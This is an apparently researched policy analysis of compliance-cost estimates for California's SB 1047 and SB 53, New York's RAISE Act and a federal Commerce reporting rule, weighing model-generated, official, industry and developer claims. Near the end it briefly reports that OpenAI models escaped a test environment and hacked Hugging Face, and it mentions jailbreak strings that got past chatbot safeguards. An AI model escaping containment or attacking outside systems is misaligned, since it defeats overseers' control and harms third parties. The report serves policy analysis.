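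| Commerce Department reporting | 333, by Rinehart's division | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

The models' estimates in the table are not all much higher than the official figures, although Rinehart wrote that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure, its range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one, and its answer on the Commerce rule is also lower. Grok's answer on that rule is only 14% above the official figure. In his June article, Rinehart summarized the same test more cautiously and more accurately, writing that the models often gave figures similar to the official ones but with higher costs in later years.

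The estimates differ more for later years. The state's economists assumed that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, which gives 18 to 36 hours a year for risk assessments. ChatGPT's estimate was 40 to 150 hours, and those from Claude and Grok were 150 to 240. The models' later-year estimates are roughly 40% to 60% of their first-year estimates. For automated decisions, however, ChatGPT's estimate of 40 to 150 hours overlaps considerably with the official estimate of 36 to 108.

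Rinehart also converted the California hours into ten-year dollar totals, which appear to be about ten times too high. For risk assessments, he cites official costs of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Those costs add up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years before discounting, but he gives $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for automated decisions are too high by the same factor. The mistake doesn't affect his figures in hours, but the dollar totals need to be recalculated before anyone quotes them.

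### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The Commerce rule is the closest of the three to the state bills. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed it in September 2024 to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It would have covered very large computing clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold the state bills also use.

The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter about any covered activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about cybersecurity, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and safety test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would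 still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The bureau estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents". It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It didn't give a figure per company, show how it had arrived at 5,000, or convert the hours into dollars. The amount of work would have depended heavily on the detailed questions, which the bureau hadn't written yet, and the proposed rule let it ask about matters beyond the listed topics.

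The 333 hours in Rinehart's comparison is 5,000 divided by 15. Since 15 was the bureau's highest count of companies, this is the lowest average its numbers allow. With five companies the average would have been 1,000 hours, and with four it would have been 1,250. Claude's answer of 1,140 hours, which Rinehart counted as more than three times the official estimate, would therefore have agreed with it if four or five companies had to report. (The 5,000 hours was also a yearly figure, and he compared it with the models' answers for the first year alone.)

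Rinehart reports that three trade groups with members in the technology industry, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected that 5,000 hours was far too low for quarterly reporting, but he doesn't quote a figure from any of them. Their view carries some weight because they could ask their members how long such work takes, but they also had a reason to make the rule look expensive.

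He does quote an estimate from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, who told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Spread over 333 hours, even the lower amount would be about $1,700 an hour, so Wan must have had far more work in mind than the bureau did. The article doesn't explain how she got the figures, and her company sells payment services to shops, so she may not have based them on experience of training large models.

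Some criticism concerned which companies should report rather than how long a report takes. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that a threshold based on computing power could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, and there is no sign that the bureau finished the rule. Without quarterly reports from companies, nobody could check whether 5,000 hours was too low.

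In January 2024, the bureau had sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. It could have asked those companies how long their answers took and used that in its estimate. The proposed rule mentions the survey but gives no hours from it.

### Whether official estimates are too low

Rinehart suggested that agencies may be systematically underestimating what AI rules cost. He was fairly open about the weakness of the evidence, calling all the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a "gut check". But he still treated the gap between the models' figures and the official ones as a sign that the official ones were wrong.

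The gap between the official estimates and the models' estimates doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and both could be far off in the same direction. The official figures are judgments by economists and government analysts, and the models' figures came from software trained on text. Neither the March nor the June article records the hours a company actually worked under any of these rules.

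For risk assessments, the official estimate of 120 hours is arguably better founded than the models' estimates, because the economists talked to people in industry before choosing it. The models had only the rule and what they learned in training, which could include a lot of advice from law firms and compliance vendors. Both have a reason to describe new rules as demanding, though it is hard to know how much this affected the models' answers.

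The estimates may also measure different things. The state's economists based their figure for automated decisions on what they called the "regulatory delta", which is close to an incremental cost. Rinehart asked the models how many hours a company would need to comply, which is closer to a direct cost. A model's estimate could therefore be higher even if it matched the economists' on every task. The economists also counted only programmers' time for that regulation, while a compliance officer would probably also think of lawyers and training sessions.

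Company size causes another mismatch. The California regulations apply to a share of about 52,000 businesses, many of them fairly small, and the economists needed an average. A model playing a compliance officer may base its estimate on a large corporation with a compliance department. All three models' responses included the caveat that the hours would depend significantly on company size.

Rinehart better supports his more modest claim that official burden estimates are unreliable. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 200 burden estimates the office examined, 76 did not convert the hours into dollars. Many agencies relied on the personal judgment of staff, and officials were skeptical of their own numbers. The office described many estimates as "not based on objective, rigorous, or internally consistent methodologies".

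But it found errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. An official figure such as 5,000 hours could therefore be far too high or far too low.

His point about later years is the most persuasive part of the comparison. The official range of 15% to 30% looks like a rule of thumb, and there is good reason to doubt it for frontier AI, because a company may release several new models a year and has to repeat some of the work for each. But the models' answers are also a rule of thumb, and they are not evidence that the right share is 40% or 60%.

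Rinehart hoped that models might eventually do better, and pointed to a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They gave the models long interviews with each person, then measured how well the simulated people matched the real ones. Rinehart gave his models only a job title and a legal text, and he had no real compliance officers to compare them with.

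A fair test would use a rule that companies already follow. A researcher would collect time records from a sample of companies, ask several models for estimates without showing them the records, and compare the models' and the agency's estimates with the recorded hours. Each model would need to be asked the same question many times, since its answers can vary considerably. Rinehart does not report doing this in either article. The models he used in 2025 are also far weaker than current ones, although a stronger model would still need information about how companies organize the work.

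In his June article, he took the wide range of answers on RAISE as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be in practice. The range could instead come from the question, which doesn't specify the company's size, how many models it releases, or whether to count work already under way, so each answer depends on the assumptions behind it. Even on the Commerce rule, which was mostly a set of reporting deadlines, the highest answer was four times the lowest. A company that knows its own staff and products would have a much less uncertain estimate than the models did.

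Large developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026. They could supply the missing records by logging the hours they spend on compliance, but none is known to have published such records.

### Work that the hours leave out

Burden hours cover only a company's own staff time, most of it spent on documents. For the yearly audit, the Claude breakdown includes 300 to 400 hours in the first year for choosing an auditor, preparing material, and reviewing and publishing the report. Under the versions of the bills that required an audit, the auditor's fee would be extra and might well exceed the cost of the staff time.

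The breakdown also includes time for writing down test procedures and results, but not for running the tests. Safety tests of a frontier model can require specialist staff, outside experts and a lot of computing power. Similarly, the breakdown includes time for describing security measures but not for putting them in place. A lawyer and an engineer might describe a company's protections for its model weights in a few days, but building those protections could take a whole team years.

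Whether an estimate should include these costs depends on the version of the bill. RAISE as passed in June 2025 required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer with weak safeguards would have had to improve them, which could have taken far more time than the paperwork. The final law relies more on disclosure, so it directly requires much less new testing or security work, although a developer must keep running any test it promises in its framework.

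The cost of delay is harder to express in hours. The breakdown includes 60 to 80 hours for senior managers to coordinate the safety framework, but a launch that waits two weeks for their approval could cost the company far more than their time. Their review may not delay the launch at all if they read the documents while engineers are still finishing the model.

No staffing figure has surfaced from the bills' sponsors, Wiener, Bores and Gounardes. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an article in favor of the bill, measures safety work in months. In its hypothetical example, one company tests a model for six months while a competitor tests for three and launches first. The slower company loses customers and cuts its testing to three months the next time, then two, then one.

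If a law prevented that cut, and ten people spent the additional three months testing at 40 hours a week, the law would add about 5,200 hours for a single model. That is nearly twice the highest first-year estimate that Rinehart got for the entire bill. However, none of the three state laws or bills sets a minimum testing period, so the number of extra hours would depend on how much testing each developer would have dropped without the law.

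## Business groups' claims of economic loss

Even the highest estimate of staff time for RAISE, 2,810 hours, is less than a year and a half of one person's work. Business groups warned of far larger losses because they expected companies to respond to the bills by closing, moving or investing in other states. Most gave no figure. The main exception, a short report on SB 1047, contains many large numbers but no estimate of what the bill would have cost.

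### The Encina report on SB 1047

*Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* is a six-page slide presentation by the economics firm Encina Advisors, dated 12 August 2024. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state because of SB 1047. It didn't say how large those portions were, and wrote on the same page that the loss was "difficult" to quantify because the industry was so new.

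Neither Encina nor the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which publicized the report, named a client. The client was most likely the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with CalChamber, which includes the report in a list of its own. Encina had already analyzed two labor bills for the foundation, according to CalChamber's *Economic Analyses Assess Job Loss, Budget Impact of Job Killer Bills*.

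The report's main figures are these:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages | All California employment in one research industry code in 2023 |
| About $1.86 billion in state income tax | Encina's estimate of the tax on those wages |
| $27.4 billion in startup funding | 803 investments in San Francisco Bay Area AI startups in 2023 |
| $17.6 billion in capital gains tax | California's estimated revenue from all capital gains in 2023 |
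| 32 companies | Californian companies on a Forbes list of 50 promising private AI companies |

These figures measure exposure, meaning the size of industries and tax bases that include AI companies. The jobs, wages and income tax all come from industry code 541715, which covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences. Encina chose the code because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic fall under it. Ask Kodiak's *national industry 541715* lists computers among the code's fields, but also botany, fisheries, forests, oceanography and veterinary research, so the totals include jobs in those fields too.

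The code probably also misses many AI workers, since a large technology company may report its AI staff under a software or internet code. The figure of 111,259 jobs could therefore be higher or lower than California's AI employment. It is certainly far higher than the number of jobs at companies with a model covered by SB 1047. The average workplace in the code had about 32 employees, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June 2024 that the bill's threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

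Encina's income tax figure comes to about $16,700 per worker, roughly what a single person earning the average wage of $215,968 would owe. Some married workers would owe less, but this matters little compared with how many of the workers would lose their jobs or move.

Most of the 803 startup deals also involved companies that could not have afforded to train a model covered by SB 1047. The average investment was about $34 million, a third of what a company would have had to spend on computing power for a single model before the bill covered it, though a few startups had raised much more.

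Capital gains tax is the least connected to the bill, because it includes gains on any company's shares and on property. Encina Advisors acknowledged that AI companies produced only a portion of it. The firm also described the rise from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion over ten years as 32%, when it is about 132%, probably because someone dropped the first digit. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) repeats the error. The error suggests that nobody checked the arithmetic, though it doesn't help the report's case, because it understates the growth.

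The report is also inconsistent about AI job postings. It cites one source that puts the Bay Area's share of the US total at 59% and another that puts all of California's at 15.31%. The Bay Area is in California, so the two sources must define AI jobs very differently. CalChamber repeated the 59% figure but left out the 15.31% figure and Encina's caveat that the loss was difficult to quantify.

### From exposure to loss

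To predict a loss from any of these figures, Encina would have needed two more terms:

> predicted loss = exposure × share that belongs to covered developers × share of that which leaves because of the law

The report doesn't estimate what share of the income tax came from covered developers or how much of that share would leave because of the bill, and the result depends almost entirely on both. If covered developers accounted for 10% of the income tax and 5% of that left, California would lose about $9 million a year. If both shares were 50%, it would lose $465 million. Even then, some employees of departing companies would find other jobs in California and keep paying tax there.

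CalChamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses* gives Encina's estimates for four other bills in 2022, ranging from about 2,100 lost jobs for a bill on publishing pay data to as many as 1.02 million for a bill on a 32-hour work week.

Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) shows the full calculation for another AI bill, SB 7, which would have let workers appeal some decisions that employers make with software. Encina assumed that 5% of affected workers would appeal each year and that each appeal would take 6 to 12 hours of staff time. It also assumed that 2% of workers at larger companies would ask for their data and that each request would take 12 to 24 hours. Encina estimated that this work would require the equivalent of 2,155 to 4,311 full-time employees, costing employers $524 million to $1.05 billion a year at $242,965 per employee.

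The assumptions are open to challenge. For example, Encina assumed that all these employees would earn a human resources manager's pay, although clerks could probably handle many of the data requests. But readers can replace any number they doubt. If only 1% of workers appealed, the lower estimate would fall to about $355 million.

For SB 1047, a similar calculation would have needed the number of covered developers, the hours and outside fees for each duty, and the share of the work developers already did. The 2024 report contains none of these, so it gives no compliance cost.

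A group quoting another's estimate may omit the lower end of its range, even when the range is sound. In a letter to Governor Newsom, the trade group CTA (2025) wrote that SB 7 could cost "up to $1 billion" and attributed the analysis to CalChamber.

### The argument for a large loss

The argument in Encina Advisors' report is stronger than its figures. In its best form, the argument does not depend on the law covering many companies at first. Startup investors expect to wait years for a return, so they care whether a law might cover the company later and what would happen if it did. If they can't tell, and the possible liability is large, they may prefer to fund a company in another state. Encina noted that other states already had clusters of AI companies and that moving there would cost less than moving abroad.

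Encina gave three reasons for the uncertainty, two of them from a question-and-answer article published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The first, from that article, was that it was unclear whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries, data purchases, earlier training runs or, for a company that modifies someone else's model, the cost of the original.

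The June text of the bill had already resolved most of these questions. The $100 million covered only the computing power used to train the model, priced at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, so salaries and data did not count. Modified models had a separate threshold based on the computing power used in the modification, which excluded the cost of the original model. The text was less clear about how developers should treat failed or earlier training runs.

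Encina also argued that more and more startups would cross the bill's computing threshold, because it was fixed while computing kept getting cheaper. But the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in computing power. If prices fell far enough, a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost less than that and fall outside the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified this as a possible gap that only the legislature could close. More companies would still have come under the law as they raised enough money for very large training runs, but they would hardly have been small startups.

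The most persuasive reason is the remaining one, that developers could not give the safety assurances the bill demanded. In 2023, researchers found strings of apparently meaningless text that made several leading chatbots produce content their developers had tried to block. If safeguards can fail this way, a developer may not be able to affirm that its model poses no unreasonable risk.

SB 1047 covered mass casualties and enormous damage, so a developer would not have violated it just because its chatbot could be tricked into writing something offensive. The objection would have mattered for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and the bill's supporters wanted the developer of such a model to hesitate. But a company might have struggled to tell whether its model was that capable.

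The committee shared some of this doubt. Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for a model until someone else modified it using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that would have brought a new model under the bill. OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 training examples were enough to begin changing a model's behavior. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. Its solution was to let a state regulator adjust the thresholds starting in 2027.

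Despite this, the committee's overall answer to critics was that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", because the bill covered only very expensive models, called for risk assessments much like those developers already claimed to carry out, and required a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control. The committee offered no cost figure either, and its point about risk assessments depends on whether developers were really carrying them out.

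Encina's report is dated three days before the amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division. CalChamber's article about the report, published on 23 August, doesn't mention that the analysis predates them. But CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a flyer urging Assembly members to vote no, acknowledges that recent amendments had addressed some concerns, such as the penalty of perjury. By then the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance", as the June version had. CalChamber's coalition objected to the new wording as well, arguing that a developer could never rule out what other people might do with its model.

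The report also doesn't address whether moving would have freed a developer from SB 1047's requirements. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, Senator Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would have kept the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers, a much bigger sacrifice. A company might still have moved in protest, or to keep its staff away from California's courts and whistleblower rules, but Encina didn't make either argument.

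### Claims by trade groups and investors

CalChamber and its allies continued to warn of high costs until Newsom decided on SB 1047. In its request for a veto, CalChamber (2024) called the requirement that computing companies identify their customers "industry-killing". Trade groups including SIIA (2024) wrote that the bill would "hurt the California economy". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicts that the bill would drive technology companies and their tax revenue out of the state. More than 140 technology companies signed an open letter against the bill by the startup investor Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatures indicate that many companies shared the worry, but most of the signatories were probably too small for the bill to cover.

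The table lists the cost claims that these groups and others made about each bill.

| Who made the claim | Bill | Claim | Number and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber coalition, 2024 | SB 1047 | "High compliance costs" and a "potentially devastating impact" on AI companies | None |
| Chamber of Progress | SB 1047 | Companies would leave with their tax revenue | None |
| CalChamber coalition, July 2025 | SB 53 | A risk of "substantial compliance costs" | None |
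| Chamber of Progress, July 2025 | SB 53 | AI development could move "out of state or abroad" | None |
| CalChamber, TechNet, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, September 2025 | SB 53 | "Significant costs" for responsible developers; excessive penalties | Only the bill's own $1 million maximum penalty |
| Chamber of Progress, 2025 | RAISE | No clear rationale or "concrete benefit to public welfare" | None |
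| American Innovators Network, 2025 | RAISE and other New York bills | Overregulation could eliminate "thousands" of technology jobs | "Thousands", with no published method |

In the SB 53 letters, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced in its July analysis, the specific requests are more useful than the general statements about cost. CalChamber's coalition asked lawmakers to accept existing model cards in place of a new transparency report, to protect contractors under the whistleblower rules without defining them as employees, and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. A company could have estimated the particular costs behind these requests, such as the hours needed to write a second document about the same model.

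The September bill let developers put the required information in a system card or model card. It removed contractors' protection altogether, which went further than the coalition had asked. It didn't add a period for correcting violations, and the three trade groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". That amount is a maximum, and the bill tied the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the full amount for a minor mistake.

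The coalition also argued that SB 53 should cover models based on their risk, regardless of the developer's size, because a small company could build a dangerous model. This argument may be sound on safety grounds, but it is somewhat at odds with the coalition's complaint about cost, because the change would have extended the same duties to companies with less money to meet them.

Chamber of Progress, an industry group that supported neither California bill, focused on startups. It argued that SB 53's planning requirements would take staff and money away from new products, and that uncertainty could drive AI work away from California. In its letter, it also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the July text it was responding to set the threshold only by number of operations. The committee then added a revenue floor of $100 million, which removed most of the burden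 on startups by the end of the hearing. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) similarly asked the state to avoid liability rules that would push smaller developers out.

In New York, Andreessen Horowitz backed the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that ran advertisements against RAISE. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* quotes one advertisement's claim that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". The network did not answer the publication's questions. RAISE as passed covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so the losses would have had to occur at a handful of very large companies or at smaller ones that relied on their models, and the advertisement didn't specify which.

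The network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. Its Google advertisements against RAISE appeared more than six million times. The spending suggests that the network's backers expected the bills to cost them something, but it is a poor measure of how much, because they may have opposed the bills on principle or worried that other states would copy the bills.

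Andreessen Horowitz also funds Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws like RAISE. It is unclear whether the committee ever estimated what RAISE would cost developers.

### Evidence since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so researchers can in principle check whether developers left California in response. The evidence from early 2026 is indirect. In January, Fan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, counted 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California. Fan, who works for the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed SB 53, also warned that regulatory uncertainty could threaten the state's lead. In April, the Pacific Research Institute (2026), a critic of California's business climate, described families and businesses as "fleeing the Golden State" but still placed the center of the AI boom in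 the Bay Area.

Both organizations had a reason to point out an exodus of AI companies, which makes their description of California as the industry's center more credible. But Fan published within weeks of the law taking effect, too early to see much of a response. His count of 33 is one more than Encina's 32, but the difference could reflect which companies were on each list. A count of headquarters would also miss a company that kept its headquarters in San Francisco but did all its new hiring in Seattle.

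Funding figures are even easier to misread because they come from different datasets that may count different companies. Fan puts California's share of US AI startup funding at 51% between July 2024 and June 2025. Encina reported that the Bay Area alone received 52.6% of global AI funding in 2023 and that US companies received 73%, which would put the Bay Area's share of US funding at about 72%. The gap between 72% and 51% may therefore not reflect a real fall, and the later period ended three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

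It is unclear whether any covered developer has moved staff out of California or withheld a model there because of the law. A withheld model would be fairly easy to document, since customers in the state would notice they couldn't use it. The law's effect on staff moves would be much harder to isolate, because companies also move for cheaper housing, lower taxes or more electricity. Researchers could compare covered developers with other AI companies in California before and after January 2026, but so few developers are covered that one company's decision could change the result.

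Even good data of this kind would only weakly test Encina's prediction about SB 1047, because California never enacted that bill. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's audits and its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the Legislative Analyst's Office describes SB 53's requirements as "focused largely on the public reporting" of capabilities, risks and incidents. If developers stayed under SB 53, that would be evidence against Chamber of Progress's warning about that law, but they might still have left under the stricter bill. If some left, Encina's conclusion would be more plausible, but the data wouldn't show how many more would have left under SB 1047.

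## What developers and sponsors said about duties already met

The companies that train frontier models are in the best position to know what these bills would cost them, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not known to have published an estimate in dollars or hours for any of the three. In public, they have made four kinds of claim: that they already do what the bill requires, that they could comply at an acceptable cost, that the bill duplicates other rules, or that it would do harm. Companies that say they already meet the requirements, or that other rules already impose them, imply that the bill would add little cost. Calling the cost acceptable doesn't imply that it is low, because a rich company may accept a large one.

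Anthropic said that it and "many other" companies already met most of the duties in SB 53. OpenAI did not go that far, but it wrote that a European code it planned to sign had requirements similar to many of California's proposals. We found no such statement from Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, and Meta's main objection to SB 1047 suggested the opposite. These statements do not establish whether the companies' practices actually matched the duties.

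### SB 1047

Anthropic commented on SB 1047 almost duty by duty in two letters. In July 2024, while asking for amendments, it described the required safety frameworks as "broadly similar in spirit" to ones developers had adopted voluntarily. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a policy from Magic, a smaller developer. It added that 16 companies had promised at an AI summit in Seoul that May to publish such frameworks.

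A voluntary framework that is similar in spirit to what a law requires may still need a lot of new text. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the final bill required a document specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The document also had to explain how the developer's tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when the developer would shut the model down. A company with a good voluntary framework that didn't mention shutdown would have had most of the document, but would have needed to add that section.

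On 21 August, after lawmakers had adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill probably presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours" given "the importance of averting catastrophic misuse". It did not call the burden small. It believed the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it wasn't certain.

In the August letter, Anthropic claimed existing practice only for the safety framework. It wrote that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar frameworks, while some other companies had none or had been vague about theirs. It had doubts about several other duties:

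- Auditors would have had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", under binding rules from a state agency. Anthropic worried that poorly designed audits might not focus on the core safety questions.
- The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred, which Anthropic saw as an opening for overreach.
- Anthropic still objected to the customer checks for cloud providers, the short deadline for incident reports and the breadth of the whistleblower rules.

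The developer most favorable to the bill said that it already met one duty and could probably manage the others if the state used its powers with restraint.

Zvi, who supported SB 1047, also said the audit was the first duty that someone might reasonably call a real and otherwise unnecessary cost. He cited a prediction market, which he called very lightly traded, that put the chance of an audit being available for less than $500,000 at 81%. That price would be at most 0.5% of the $100 million in computing power that brought a model under the bill, though a developer would have paid it every year.

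OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener, also dated 21 August, saying that the bill would threaten the growth of California's AI industry, slow innovation and lead engineers to leave the state. The company claimed harm to California more than to itself. It didn't name a duty that it couldn't meet, and it gave no cost. Its main objection was that federal agencies, not California's Attorney General and a state board, should deal with risks such as biological and nuclear weapons.

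OpenAI also claimed some existing safety practices, writing that the federal government's voluntary commitments on AI safety had "reinforced our existing practices". It didn't mention audits, a shutdown capability or liability. Its argument that federal policy already covered the subject soon weakened, because it relied partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five months later.

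Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the bill would require developers to formalize safety evaluations they had already publicly committed to. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he added that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision and had acknowledged that the bill was implementable. He was nearly right about the provisions, since OpenAI objected to state enforcement but not to any particular duty. But OpenAI did not write in its letter that it could implement the bill, and its not mentioning the duties doesn't mean it agreed to them.

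Google and Meta predicted that the bill would do harm. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's view that it would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, but no public quotation from it about cost or existing practice has been found. All three companies said little about the whistleblower rules, perhaps because they had no objection or did not want to argue against whistleblowers in public.

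Meta executive Rob Sherman wrote in a June 2024 letter that SB 1047 created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He argued that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill required, and that it placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models, which anyone can download and modify. If no accepted tests existed, Meta could hardly have been meeting the testing duty already.

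The letter came about a month after Meta joined the Seoul commitments on safety testing and frameworks. The two positions are compatible, because a company can promise to develop tests that it doesn't have yet. The commitments were also voluntary, so a company that fell short of them would mostly face criticism, while under SB 1047 it might have faced a court order, or damages after a disaster.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, and compared regulating AI to regulating other potentially risky products. He did not say what xAI already did or what compliance would cost it, and no statement from xAI about the bill's cost has been found.

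### SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This is the clearest statement by any developer that companies were already doing what one of the three bills would require.

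Anthropic applied the claim to five requirements: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, whistleblower protection, and penalties for companies that break the commitments in their frameworks. Its only examples were its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards, which correspond to the frameworks and the transparency reports. Some of the other requirements could not literally have been existing practice. For instance, California had no office collecting reports of critical safety incidents before the law.

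Anthropic also wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had "adopted similar approaches". This is a competitor's description rather than the companies' own, and it does not cover Meta or xAI.

Anthropic's claim about SB 53 was stronger than the one it had made about SB 1047, probably in large part because the version of SB 53 it endorsed lacked SB 1047's audits and customer checks and allowed more time for incident reports. The SB 53 claim therefore can't support a low cost estimate for SB 1047.

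In the same post, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. If so, measuring the law's incremental cost against current practice understates it.

Anthropic still had to do some work to comply. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan describes how the company evaluates and limits risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and how it would respond to an incident.

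OpenAI's main public concern in 2025 was duplicate requirements. That August, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom on the company's behalf in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He said OpenAI intended to sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with EU law, and that the code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it signed the code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

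The European code overlaps with much of SB 53, but Wiener's office pointed out that developers send their safety plans privately to an EU agency, while California requires them to publish theirs. The federal agreement that OpenAI described was for testing models' national security capabilities. A developer could have such an agreement without publishing a framework or protecting whistleblowers, so treating it as compliance would have removed those duties as well as duplicate paperwork.

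A day later, OpenAI (2025) posted a summary of the letter in which it argued that California should exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules. Although OpenAI was asking for relief at the time, it wrote that large firms could "absorb those costs" but that young companies often couldn't. Neither the letter nor the summary names SB 53, so it isn't clear which version of the bill or which duties OpenAI had in mind.

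Companies may have been more specific in private. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that critics of SB 53 made their case mostly in Wiener's office. They said the bill would force companies to file needless paperwork, reveal trade secrets and follow a patchwork of state laws. The complaint about paperwork could still be consistent with a low cost if companies already did the safety work and saw no point in reporting on it.

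### OpenAI's 2026 request for a stricter law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it now called an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, which fell outside SB 53's reporting rules according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

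OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for this kind of behavior during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It had begun building such safeguards, which it said took "substantial engineering work", needed "meaningful compute" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

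This is a rare case of a large developer describing a safety cost it had actually incurred. SB 53 doesn't require this monitoring, so it would become a compliance cost only if California adopted the proposal. Even then, it's unclear how much of the cost the amendments would add, because The Next Web reports that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor models during training if they failed.

### RAISE

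OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Governor Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that both companies told *The New York Times* that having similar laws in two large states was good for AI policy overall. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* quotes Anthropic's Sarah Heck as hoping that the two laws would inspire Congress.

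Neither company is known to have said what RAISE would cost or to have claimed that it already met the law's duties. When the companies expressed support, Hochul had already negotiated terms close to SB 53, and they welcomed the similarity between the two states' laws. Their support is therefore weak evidence about the stricter original text that she signed. No company is known to have commented on the cost of the March 2026 amendment.

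More detailed comments probably exist. Assembly member Bores told Transformer that he gave the top AI companies an early draft and then a second one in December 2024, before introducing the bill, and that some groups offered "very substantive engagement". Any such comments would be better evidence than a press statement, because a company that wants a clause changed usually has to explain what is wrong with it.

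### Statements by developer and bill

The table includes only what companies said about their own practice, cost, duplication or harm. "No statement found" means that none was found on those subjects, though the company may have commented on the bill in other ways.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
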